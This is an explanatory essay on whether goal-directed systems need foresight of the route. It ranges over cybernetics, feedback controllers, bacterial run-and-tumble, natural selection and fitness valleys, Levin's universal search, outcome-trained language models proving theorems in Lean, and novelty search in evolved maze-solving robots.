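# Foresight and knowing what you want: does a system need to understand how to reach its goal?

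## What is the difference between having a target and foreseeing the route?

Goal-directed behaviour tends towards a particular outcome. A person driving to an airport shows it, and so does a torpedo that homes in on a ship. Engineers, biologists, psychologists and philosophers have all tried to work out what a system needs in order to behave this way. They usually mention both a definite outcome that the system tends towards and some ability to work out beforehand which actions lead there. People generally have both, which makes the two easy to confuse. But a system can have one without the other, and the question is how much it can achieve when it has a definite outcome and little or no ability to foresee how to reach it.

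The *target* is the set of outcomes that a system tends to bring about, or that someone built or trained it to bring about. For someone driving a passenger to the airport, that is any outcome in which the passenger reaches the gate before it closes. A *checker* is a procedure for judging whether, or how well, a result meets the target, but it doesn't help produce one. Looking to see whether the gate is still open shows whether the trip succeeded, but it doesn't help the driver choose between two roads. The *route* is the sequence of actions and intermediate states that leads from the starting point to the outcome, in this case the turns and the streets. *Foresight* is the ability to choose among possible actions by predicting what they would lead to. A driver who avoids the bridge at five o'clock because they expect a forty-minute queue is using foresight.

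A system's predictions come from its *world model*, the information inside it from which one could predict the consequences of actions. An example is the driver's memory of the streets and of when they fill up. The psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) described an early version of the idea in *The Nature of Explanation*. He suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions, try out alternatives on the model, and act on the best of them. He wrote that people can design a bridge this way in their minds, instead of building one bridge after another and sending a train over each. The model doesn't have to look like what it represents, as long as it works the same way in the respects that matter. The term is still not much more exact. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, use it to mean a predictive model of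 an agent's environment, as this report does. Ngo (2026), in *On Goal-Models*, separates a model of how an agent thinks the world is from a model of how it wants the world to be, and admits to not knowing what a world-model is.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation, however the system computes it. "Follow the signs with an aeroplane on them" is a policy that a driver can carry out without knowing where the next sign will lead. A *planner* chooses actions by comparing their predicted consequences with a target, like the driver who weighs the bridge against the ring road. Planners have policies too, since they also end up with an action for each situation, but many policies involve no planning.

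### Four combinations

A system can have a target with or without foresight, and something close to foresight can exist without a target.

| | Foresight | No foresight |
|---|---|---|
| **Target** | A chess engine that searches ahead | A thermostat |
| **No target** | A weather model | A falling rock |

A chess engine tries out possible moves and replies and scores the resulting positions before it moves a piece. A thermostat compares the current temperature with its setting and switches the heating on or off, without predicting how warm the room will be in an hour.

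The weather model computes tomorrow's rain, but nothing in it favours rain over sunshine, so it has no target among the states of the weather. It also chooses nothing, so it has only the predictive half of foresight. Craik's own example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that traces the height of the tide at a given port by adding together oscillations of several frequencies. Its prediction becomes foresight in the full sense only when someone supplies a target and makes a choice, as a harbour master does when using the result to pick an hour for sailing.

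Rocks reliably end up on the ground, and people disagree about whether that makes the ground their target. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, comes close to saying it does. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations into a small set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls to the bottom even after a push to one side. Billiard balls in motion do not qualify, and neither does a satellite, which has no tendency to return to its old orbit after a nudge.

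Flint treats having a target as a matter of degree. A barrier across the slope stops the ball for good, whereas a robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over. The robot is also easy to redirect, because changing a few memory registers gives it a new destination, and no change that small would do the same for a ball in a valley. William James had used much the same test in his *Principles of Psychology*, in a passage reprinted in *Adapted Behavior as the Control of Perception*. Air bubbles rise through water, and so does a frog that needs air. Under an upturned jar full of water, the bubbles stay pressed against the glass, while the frog goes back down and explores until it finds a way round the rim. James called this "the fixed end, the varying means". By that test, a rock that stops at a ledge has no real target, though a ball in a valley arguably has a weak one.

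A target in this sense need not be written down anywhere in the system. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, points out that a thermostat represents its set temperature explicitly, while a plant, which reaches complicated ends in complicated surroundings, has no obvious part that stores them. Demski also places the guided missile somewhere between the thermostat and the chess program. It may use a simple world model to track the object it is chasing and then compute a course from a formula, without trying out alternatives, though Demski is not certain that real missiles work this way. So foresight comes in degrees too, and the table shows only the extremes, with a good deal in between.

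### What "knowing how" can mean

People who ask whether a system needs to know how to reach its target may mean whether it needs to predict anything at all, whether it must predict the whole route before it starts, or whether it must be able to explain the route. This ambiguity causes trouble, as a well-known story about navigators shows.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who was studying how people used a computer-controlled photocopier, began her thesis, *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), with a contrast between two kinds of navigator. She quotes Gerald Berreman's summary of Thomas Gladwin's research on Truk, in Micronesia. In this account, the European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it, and when something unexpected happens he revises the plan before he responds. The Trukese navigator sets off with an objective but no plan. He steers by the wind, the waves, the current,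 the stars and the sound of water along the hull. He can point to his objective whenever asked, "but he cannot describe his course". Suchman thought human action is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's, whether or not it is planned.

The Trukese navigator should not be classed with the thermostat. Stahl (1977), in *Cognitive Processes in Navigation*, used Gladwin's later book on Puluwat, another island in the area, to list what its navigators had to learn by heart, including the star courses and special marks for 55 sea routes, some of them several days long. Part of the teaching took place on shore, with pebbles on the sand standing for stars and islands. Under way, the navigator kept a running estimate of his position. The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins, in *Sailing the open ocean without instruments*, says that Micronesian navigators out of sight of land imagine that the canoe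 stands still while the islands ahead move towards it and those off to the side slide past. Hutchins thinks this picture makes it easier to relate the canoe, the islands and the stars to one another, although he never sailed with the navigators and says he cannot be sure of his account.

If Hutchins is even roughly right, these navigators had a rather good world model. Their voyages show that a person can reach a small island across hundreds of miles of ocean without a charted course or the ability to describe the course to an anthropologist, but they aren't evidence that anyone could do it without predicting anything.

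A planner, by definition, compares predicted consequences with a target, so it must have some foresight. The definition leaves open how far ahead it must predict before taking the first step. A driver who knows that the ring road leads towards the airport can sensibly set off without knowing the one-way system around the terminal. A system can also plan without explaining its reasons in words, as a chess engine can when it examines an enormous number of positions. Whether a system needs any prediction at all is an open question only for things that may not be planners, such as thermostats and habits.

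### Whose ignorance is it?

Another mistake is to take an onlooker's ignorance for the system's own. In the best-known example, from *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is a better player than a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player cannot predict either man's moves. He can only guess the best move on the board, and his guess is the same for both. But if he believes Kasparov is better, he can predict that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won.

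Yudkowsky's other example is a visitor to an unfamiliar city whose local friend drives him to the airport. The visitor cannot predict which way the car will turn at each junction. He still expects to reach the airport, and would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of town. Yudkowsky observes that ordinary prediction starts from the present state and works forward, whereas the visitor can predict the arrival without even knowing the starting point.

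The driver may know the route even though the visitor doesn't. In Yudkowsky's example, the visitor can make his prediction only if he believes that his friend, the driver, plans well enough and knows enough about the city. Similarly, the weak player can't guess Kasparov's moves, but that is no reason to think Kasparov doesn't look ahead.

Being able to predict that Kasparov will win, but not which moves he will make, is no reason to think that he foresees the route. One commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* objected that a thermostat's owner is in exactly the same position. With the dial at 20°C, the owner can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. We happen to know how the thermostat chooses its actions and know almost nothing about how Kasparov chooses his, which the commenter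 called "merely ignorance, not mysteriousness". The objection seems right, at least about foresight. Systems that look ahead and systems that don't can both reach a predictable ending by unpredictable steps, so this pattern can be good evidence of a target and still be no evidence about foresight.

Another commenter asked whether gravity was a genius too, since a pinball follows a path nobody can calculate and always ends in the hole. The most useful reply was that water under gravity does not flow uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later. A chess player who gives up a queen to force mate does accept a loss now for a larger gain later. Doing so is a better sign of foresight than reliably reaching the goal, though it is not conclusive, because the player could have learned the sacrifice by rote.

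### The 1943 classification

In the same year as Craik's book, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the engineer Julian Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth distinguished purpose from prediction in a short essay on behaviour. Wiener and Bigelow had spent part of the war trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device was not a success, but Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the work led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of feedback. The essay became central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

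In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classified behaviour by what an observer can see from outside, leaving internal structure aside. They called active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy, purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this definition. A roulette wheel does not, because it is designed to be purposeless, and neither does a clock, which runs regularly but moves towards no final state.

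Next they asked whether signals from the goal correct the behaviour as it happens. When a snake strikes at a frog, the movement is probably over before anything the snake sees could alter it, so the strike is purposeful but has no feedback. They then divided behaviour with feedback into non-predictive behaviour, such as an amoeba following the source it reacts to, and predictive behaviour, such as a cat running towards where a mouse will be. They called the cat's prediction first-order, because the cat extrapolates only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, since the thrower must also foresee the stone's path, and shooting with a bow or a sling is of higher order.

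In this scheme, a system can have a target without foresight. The amoeba has a target but doesn't extrapolate. According to Rosenblueth and colleagues, the bloodhound also follows a trail without prediction, because it can learn place from scent, but not time. The scheme fits the definitions above less well in other respects. The cat predicts what the mouse will do, which is less than predicting what its own actions would lead to. The stone-thrower comes closer, because the stone's path depends on the throw. The scheme includes prediction only as a subdivision of purposeful behaviour with feedback, so it has no place for Kelvin's tide predictor. The stone-thrower also fits that category poorly, since a stone in flight can't be corrected any more than a snake in mid-strike can. Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that their criteria were mixed and that many other classifications were possible.

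In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the essay in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that he seemed to object to almost everything in it. His targets included their criteria for purpose, which were a weak point because "may be interpreted" as goal-directed is a loose standard, and Rosenblueth and colleagues had themselves called their definition vague. James's upturned jar provides a firmer standard, because an experimenter can block the animal's usual way and see whether it finds another. Rosenblueth and colleagues also made a claim that an engineer could test, that behaviour under continuous feedback is more effective than a strike with no correction, especially when the goal is moving, but becomes clumsy when the corrections overshoot.

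## How can a system reach a target without foreseeing the route?

A system that cannot predict the results of its actions can still act, detect what happened and adjust. Heating controllers, bacteria, evolving populations and programs that search for proofs all do this in some form. They differ mainly in how much information each attempt provides.

### Feedback control

A feedback controller corrects errors after they appear. For example, a heater might be set to keep a room at 20°C when it is 0°C outside. Each minute, the room loses one unit of heat for every degree it is warmer than the air outside, and the heater supplies four units for every degree the room is below 20°C. At 10°C, the heater supplies 40 units a minute and the room loses 10, so the room warms up. At 16°C, the error is four degrees, so the heater supplies 16 units a minute. The room also loses 16, so the temperature stops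 changing.

If the temperature outside then drops to −5, the room settles at 15, where the heater supplies 20 units and the room loses 20. The controller has information only about the room, not the weather, yet it has limited the drop in room temperature to one degree. If the heater had kept supplying 16 units, the room would have fallen to 11.

The room never reaches 20, because at 20 the error would be zero and so would the heat. If the heater supplies *k* units per degree of error, the remaining error is the difference between the setting and the outside temperature, divided by *k* + 1. When it is 0°C outside, raising *k* from 4 to 99 would cut the error from four degrees to a fifth of a degree. But strong corrections bring back the clumsiness that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow described. If the thermometer lags, the heater keeps heating after the room is warm enough, and the temperature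 swings back and forth.

Engineers usually remove the shortfall with an integral term. The controller keeps a running total of past errors, which grows while the room is too cold and shrinks while it is too warm, and supplies extra heat in proportion to that total. As long as the room is below 20, the total and the heat keep growing, so the temperature can settle only at 20. By then, the heat supplied in response to the total replaces all 20 units that the room is losing. If it gets colder outside, the room cools for a while, the total grows until this heat reaches 25 units, and the room returns to 20. The controller does this without an outdoor thermometer or a forecast. Its running total now matches the heat loss, but whether that amounts to a model of its surroundings is a harder question.

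### Run and tumble

A bacterium looking for food has less to go on than the heater, whose thermometer shows which way to correct. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes what happens when someone drops a grain of sugar into water containing *Escherichia coli*. The sugar concentration falls with distance from the grain, but measurements at the scale of a single cell are extremely noisy. Each cell tracks the concentration as it swims. If the concentration is rising, the cell keeps going, and if it is falling, the cell stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. The cells soon gather around the sugar.

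A cell can get closer to sugar even if it chooses every direction at random. Suppose a cell in a narrow channel picks left or right at random after every tumble, then swims for two seconds if it is heading towards the sugar and for one second if it is heading away. After 100 runs, about 50 each way, it has swum towards the sugar for about 100 seconds and away from it for about 50, so it is about 50 seconds' swim closer.

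The cell does need a short memory to compare the concentration now with the concentration a moment ago. Its sensor also adapts, so a steady high concentration soon produces no more response than a steady low one. The cell therefore reacts to whether things are getting better or worse, which is all the rule requires. Wentworth remarks that biologists readily talk about the bacterium as having an internal model and making decisions, while the equations they write for it are simple dynamical systems with the occasional feedback loop. He thinks the intuition is good, but that nobody yet knows how to get to it from the equations. The swimming rule itself depends only on the present and the recent past.

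### Selection without anticipation

Cells with a better rule for when to tumble find more food and leave more descendants, so natural selection can improve the rule. Suppose one cell in a million carries a variant that leaves 1 per cent more offspring per generation. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation, and the two are equally common after about 1,400 generations. This calculation doesn't depend on what the variant might make possible later. Mutations arise whether or not they would be useful. Many do harm, and chance eliminates most of the slightly helpful ones while they are still rare. The population improves anyway, because carriers of the harmful ones leave fewer descendants.

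This means selection can build only things whose intermediate stages are useful themselves. A patch of light-sensitive cells lets an animal tell light from dark, and a patch sunk into a cup also shows the direction of the light. Selection can favour each of these for what it does at the time, but it can't preserve a useless half-built eye just because a finished one would be useful later.

Govoni and Romanczuk (2025), in *Visuospatial navigation without distance, prediction, integration, or maps*, used a much simplified form of selection to produce agents that find a hidden goal. They placed simulated agents at random in a square arena with four distinguishable walls. In the basic version, an agent had no memory or map. It detected only which wall lay along each of a few lines of sight, not how far away the wall was. A small neural network converted that input directly into turning and speed.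 An evolutionary algorithm tested populations of networks and favoured those with the lowest scores. A network's score was the time taken to reach the goal plus the distance still remaining. Including distance helped mainly at the start, because networks that failed near the goal then scored better than those that failed far away.

Two ways of navigating evolved. Some agents travelled straight until two corners of the arena appeared at particular angles, then turned sharply. Others moved in loops that drifted towards the goal. The looping agents coped better when Govoni and Romanczuk added noise to the visual angles, but needed about twice the visual resolution to do equally well. Agents that could also see distances learned to head almost straight for the goal.

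So neither the finished agents nor the process that shaped them made any predictions, even though researchers often assume that this task requires a map. However, the arena stayed the same throughout, which made it easier than most natural environments, where an animal's surroundings change. The score, which Govoni and Romanczuk wrote, also stayed the same, whereas no one sets a score for a wild animal.

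### Generate and test

Selection improves things that already work to some extent, so it has nothing to build on when a candidate can only pass or fail. A lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, and a thief who can only pull on the shackle needs about 5,000 tries on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, 40 tries are always enough. The thief has the same target in both cases and starts out equally ignorant of the combination.

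In the 1970s the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a search procedure for the lock without clicks. It needs only a checker, and in one sense it is the best possible. As *Searching for Bobby Fisher* explains, the procedure runs every possible program, giving a program of *L* bits a share of the computing time proportional to 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the share. The programs must use a code in which none is the beginning of another, so that the shares never total more than the whole. The checker tests each answer the programs produce, and the search stops at the first one that passes.

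Now suppose that the fastest program for the problem is *L* bits long and takes time *T*, and that checking its answer takes time *V*. Because this program gets roughly a 2^−L share of the time, the whole search takes at most about

2^L × (T + V).

Nobody has to know which program it is. The factor 2^L also stays the same however large the problem gets. If the best program for factoring numbers is 60 bits long, then the search is slower by the same factor on numbers of ten digits and of ten thousand. Computer scientists call this optimal up to a constant factor, and the constant is enormous. If the best program needs one second, including the check, the search may take this long:

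| Length of the best program | Time for universal search |
|---|---|
| 10 bits | 17 minutes |
| 20 bits | 12 days |
| 40 bits | 35,000 years |
| 100 bits | 4 × 10²² years |

At 100 bits, which is only enough to store a dozen characters of text, the factor is about 10³⁰. A computer a billion times faster would still need thousands of times the age of the universe. So although a checker is enough in principle, it is often useless in practice unless the searcher has some idea which candidates to try first.

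*Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a version of universal search that uses its solutions to earlier problems to change which programs it favours. In experiments, this made the search about 1,000 times faster. Being told ten bits of the unknown program would give a similar speedup, because each known bit halves the number of candidates and 2¹⁰ is close to 1,000.

### Training on outcomes

Developers of language models now do something similar on a far larger scale. In outcome-only training, a model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks only the final results, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Nobody supplies a worked solution. In 2025 DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards for correct final answers and for following a required format. Its accuracy on a difficult American high-school mathematics competition rose from about 16 per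 cent to over 70.

Like the lock without clicks, the method gives no guidance until an attempt succeeds. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and makes 64 attempts, the chance that any of them passes is only 6 per cent. When they all fail, they all get the same mark, so there is no basis for reinforcing one over another. At a success rate of one in ten, about six of the 64 pass and can be compared with the failures. Developers therefore have to start with a model that already succeeds occasionally, or with easier problems.

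Mathematics suits this kind of training because it has very good checkers. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, accepts a proof only if each step follows logically, however strange the proof is. In 2022 OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* reported a neural network that had learned to prove high-school competition problems in Lean. More recent models also use the checker before they have a complete proof. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says Claude appears to test its hypotheses on partial Lean proofs while still working out the argument. Used this way, Lean is more like the lock that clicks, because it gives feedback before the proof is finished.

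Training on outcomes doesn't require the model to have foresight, but it can produce foresight. If predicting where a step will lead makes success more likely, the training will strengthen whatever in the model does the predicting. Natural selection, which also works only from past results, presumably produced foresight in people.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the Unique Games Conjecture

AI systems produced two well-known proofs in 2026 from different starting points. One was a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians already had a route, because Andrew Wiles had published the first correct proof in 1995. The remaining job was to formalise it, which means writing it so that a computer can check every step, including the many that mathematicians skip.

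In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete formalisation of a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, following Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's simplified version of Wiles's argument, and the proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been formalising a more modern proof. In *FLT* (2026), on the Xena blog, he wrote that as far as he understood the argument, it "faithfully follows the early literature on the proof and adds nothing". He was impressed that a machine could formalise thousands of pages of mathematics so quickly.

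A known route helps because Lean can check each intermediate theorem separately, so a failure in one doesn't invalidate the others. The agents still had to keep track of all those theorems, which they failed to do in the early attempts. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that maintains a graph of which statements depend on which.

In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) then repeated the exercise without the platform and without a researcher directing the work. A team of 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours, but with considerable help on the route. Martin and colleagues had given them 59 milestones to prove on the way to the theorem, the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the argument and 47 lemmas from the earlier run. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents can organise themselves to follow a route,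 but not much evidence about whether they can find one.

The Unique Games Conjecture had no known proof to follow. It concerns puzzles in which every rule links two variables, and the value of either one determines the value of the other. It is easy to check whether some solution satisfies all the rules, because choosing a value for one variable determines the values of those linked to it. The conjecture is about puzzles with no perfect solution. Roughly, as Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) puts it, even a poor approximation can be extremely hard to find. More exactly, the conjecture is that, with enough possible values per variable, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles where some solution satisfies nearly all the rules from puzzles where every solution breaks nearly all of them. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check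 quickly.

Windows on Theory's *On the recent proof of the 2-to-2 conjecture* (2018) reported that Khot, Minzer and Safra had completed the proof of a related conjecture. Their work implies that the problem is NP-hard when the better puzzles allow just under half of the rules to hold, instead of nearly all. So mathematicians could state the conjecture they wanted to prove and had reached something like a halfway point, but they didn't know how to prove the rest.

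In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof written by an internal model, together with a Lean certificate. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years, and her first reactions appear in Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*. She said the proof recursively constructs "a completely new bizarre code". Codes of this kind turn an assignment of values into a longer string in which a few spot checks can expose cheating, and this one differed from the two familiar codes she mentioned. She still suspected that a proof using a more natural code might exist. Lean had confirmed that the proof was correct before people could follow it. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and Aaronson wrote the next day that almost all the proofs released with it had apparently not yet been understood by any human.

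The same thing had happened on a smaller scale when a model disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry. OpenAI said the key ingredients of the disproof came, surprisingly, from algebraic number theory, a very different part of mathematics.

### How much did the models foresee?

Mathematicians didn't see the unique games proof coming, but that doesn't show how much the model foresaw. Its guesses must have been far better than random, though. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result in the October release took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, convert this very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens, which are words or fragments of words that a model produces. The unique games proof may have taken much more than the average, but even a thousand times as much would be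 tiny next to the 10³⁰ tries that a blind search may need for 100 bits, and a research paper contains far more than 100 bits.

They could have been better because the model predicted where different lines of argument would lead, or because training had given it good habits about what to write next, or both. Outsiders have little evidence about which, partly because OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so people seem to have contributed little to most of the routes.

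Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives better evidence about the first Fermat run. People wrote no mathematics for that run beyond the one-line statement of the theorem, so the agents made their own working plan, although they drew it from the published proof. On the fourth day, one agent examined a lemma that another had expected to take a few days. It worked out that the proof would need a theorem that the project had rated at months of work. It had foreseen an obstacle on a route that nobody had yet tried.

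The agents' forecasts could also be badly wrong. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, one of the main components, but the agents finished it that evening. Another time, an agent dropped its planned route only after a second agent found a mistake in it. Claude itself picked most of the published excerpts, so they may not be typical, but they suggest that the agents looked some way ahead and relied on Lean and each other to catch what they missed.

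### What trial and error needs

All of these systems need a signal with some information, the chance to try again, and errors they can survive. The signal matters most for speed. The heating controller gets the size and direction of its error at every moment, while the bacterium gets only a noisy indication of better or worse. Levin's search gets only failures until it succeeds, and the table above shows how much this slows it. A signal can also be plentiful but misleading, as when the sugar gets stronger towards a crumb and the cell ends up far from the main supply.

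Which errors a search can survive depends on what must survive for it to continue. A bacterium can swim the wrong way for a second or so and survive. In natural selection, errors routinely kill individuals, but the search continues because others reproduce. In mathematics, a failed attempt uses only computing time. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published 372 groups of results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). More than nine in ten problems led to no published result, and these failures did not affect the successful attempts.

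Engineers landing a probe on Mars get only one attempt, so they cannot use a crash to improve the landing. They can use trial and error by first crashing the probe many times in a simulation. But the simulation has to predict what the real probe would do, so the engineers are still relying on foresight.

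## When does a clear target without foresight fail?

Even when mistakes carry no penalty, trial and error can fail if the feedback is poor or misleading. Suppose a lock has ten switches, each either up or down, and opens at only one of the 1,024 possible settings. A thief who wants to open it can see at once whether a setting works. If the lock gives no other feedback, he has to try the settings one by one, which takes up to 1,024 tries and 512.5 on average.

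Now suppose a display shows how many switches are right. The thief reads it, flips one switch and reads it again. If the number goes up, the switch is now right, and if it goes down, he flips the switch back. After nine switches he has taken ten readings, and he can work out the tenth switch from the total he started with. The eleventh setting opens the lock. Someone who can work out the right setting by looking at the mechanism inside needs only one try.

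Finally, suppose someone has rewired the display to show how many switches are wrong. The lock opens when all ten are right. The thief doesn't know about the rewiring and keeps every change that raises the number, a method that programmers call hill climbing. He ends up with all ten switches wrong and the display at 10. Flipping any one of them lowers the number to 9, so he seems to have found the best setting, although it is the furthest from the right one. He would have done better without a display, because he has a chance of avoiding this outcome only if he starts with at most one switch wrong, which is true of 11 settings out of 1,024.

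The thief has the same target throughout, and he can always tell when he has reached it. Learning one fact, that the display is reversed, would let him open the lock in 11 tries again, because he could then predict that a setting with a lower number is closer to the right one.

### Waiting and stepping back

The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, argues that natural selection is always a hill climber, while people can do better. He pictures a population as a machine that receives random mutations, accepts those that increase reproduction and rejects the rest. He compares mutations to misprints in the second edition of a book. Breaking the typesetter's glasses will produce more misprints, but it won't favour the ones that happen to correct factual errors in the first edition. When no available mutation is an improvement, the population has reached a *local maximum*, even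 if a better design exists more than one step away.

Elster says this machine cannot wait. Suppose form B of a protein is better than form A, and C is better than B. A single mutation can turn A into B or into C, but none can turn B into C. If B appears first, it spreads, and the population can no longer get to C.

The machine also cannot use what Elster calls indirect strategies. Suppose instead that B is worse than A, C is better than both, and the only way from A to C is through B. Selection then removes B each time it appears, just as the thief undoes each correct switch. Elster says people routinely take "one step backwards in order to take two steps forwards". Investors, for example, consume less now so that they can consume more later. His example of waiting is patents, which slow the spread of today's inventions so that there will be more inventions to spread.

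Elster accepts that people sometimes miss the best option, but he thinks these failures need explaining. With natural selection, he thinks an explanation is needed when a population does reach the best design. This is generous to people, because being able to use indirect strategies helps only if they have some idea which backward steps will lead to something better. The thief with the rewired display, for example, fails because he can't predict what lies beyond the settings that look worse.

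### How populations cross valleys

An experiment on antibiotic resistance supports Elster's picture. Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues, in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, studied five mutations in a bacterial gene that together increase resistance to an antibiotic about 100,000-fold. The mutations could occur in 120 orders. Selection could not follow 102 of them, because four of the five mutations fail to increase resistance in some combinations. The other 18 reach the resistant form without a step back, although many are very unlikely.

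But Elster simplified the biology by assuming asexual reproduction and an unchanging environment, and by omitting drift, the random fluctuation in how many descendants each variant leaves. Populations do sometimes cross a stretch of worse intermediate forms, which biologists call a *fitness valley*. *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* gives cancers, microbes and pandemics as cases where a second mutation makes up for a harmful first one.

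Drift can carry a small population into a fitness valley. A mutation that lowers fitness by 1 per cent has about a 1 in 300 chance of taking over a population of 100, but only about a 1 in 24 billion chance in a population of 1,000. These figures come from the standard formula in Ochs and Desai (2015), *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*.

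A very large population can cross the valley without the harmful mutation taking over. The mutation only has to last until one carrier acquires the second mutation. Suppose there are 100 million individuals, each mutation occurs once in a million births, the first lowers fitness by 1 per cent and the two together raise it by 10 per cent. About 100 new carriers of the first mutation arise per generation. By the formula, each carrier's line of descendants has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a successful double mutant, so the population should cross the valley about once in 500 generations, unless an easier improvement takes over first.

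Ochs and Desai modelled that competition in a case where an easy improvement rules out the better combination. Populations of intermediate size were the most likely to take the easy improvement, even when it led to a dead end. Ochs and Desai use the chance of crossing the valley to measure "evolutionary foresight", but "foresight" is a metaphor here, since small populations drift just as readily into valleys with nothing on the other side.

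Sexual reproduction can bring together two mutations that arose in different individuals. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, calculated that a little of this mixing can help a population acquire a beneficial combination up to several orders of magnitude faster. But frequent mixing breaks up the combination as soon as it forms. If the population is also large and each mutation is quite harmful alone, the wait becomes so long that the population effectively never acquires the combination.

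A change of environment can temporarily fill in the valley. Steinberg and Ostermeier (2016), in *Environmental changes bridge evolutionary valleys*, compared four ways of evolving an antibiotic-resistance gene, and selecting first for *low* resistance produced the best versions. An initially harmful mutation opened the way to one of them. In *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, a study of evolving computer programs, programs that had evolved under a penalty for performing one logical function did better after the penalty was removed than programs that had never faced it. One of the study's two possible explanations is that the penalty filled in a valley.

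Elster knew that changing environments could have this effect and called it a chance phenomenon. That seems fair in the wild, where the climate changes regardless of whether it helps a population reach a better design. In a laboratory, people decide when the conditions change, and *Have you tried turning it off and on again?* discusses switching them deliberately to get populations off local peaks.

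So selection can take a step back, and Elster's "incapable" is wrong if read strictly. But he allowed for exceptions, and his main point still holds because nothing steers a population towards the valleys worth crossing. This matters more as valleys get wider. If each harmful step has a 1 in 300 chance of succeeding, two in a row succeed about once in 100,000 attempts. Getting from the thief's false summit to the open lock would take nine in a row, with odds of about 1 in 3 × 10²².

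### Rewarding novelty instead of progress

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) studies what happens when a search follows a misleading signal and when it ignores that signal. Its everyday example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To escape, the person first has to push their fingers further in.

In Lehman and Stanley's main experiment, an evolutionary algorithm produced neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot could sense how far away the walls were and roughly which direction the goal was in. One version of the algorithm favoured networks whose robots finished closest to the goal. The other favoured networks whose robots finished far from where other robots had finished. This second version kept an archive of earlier finishing points, so returning to an old spot earned little. They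 used the same settings for both versions and ran the algorithm with random scores as a control.

| Maze | Rewarding closeness | Rewarding novelty | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

On the medium maze, rewarding robots for finishing close to the goal worked every time but took about three times as many trials as rewarding novelty. The hard maze had dead ends that ran close to the goal, and the way through first led away from it, so rewarding closeness did no better than assigning scores at random. Rewarding novelty worked because once robots had finished all over the dead ends, they could score well only by finishing somewhere new, and the unvisited places included the rest of the route.

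A two-legged robot learning to walk gave a similar result. Walking needs a rhythm, but a robot that has just begun to swing its legs usually falls over and may cover less ground than one that topples forward. Over 50 runs, the robot covered an average of 2.88 metres in 15 seconds when its networks were evolved for distance, and 4.04 metres when they were evolved for novelty, even though they were not rewarded for going far.

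None of these searches predicted anything, so a search can overcome a misleading signal without foresight. But the third row of the table shows that novelty search depends heavily on a confined space. With two outer walls gone, a robot could always finish somewhere new by heading in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about the maze.

The method also depends on what its designers count as new. Lehman and Stanley used the robot's finishing position, which suits a task of reaching a place. When they distinguished robots only by their final distance from the goal, the success rate on the hard maze fell to 11 in 40.

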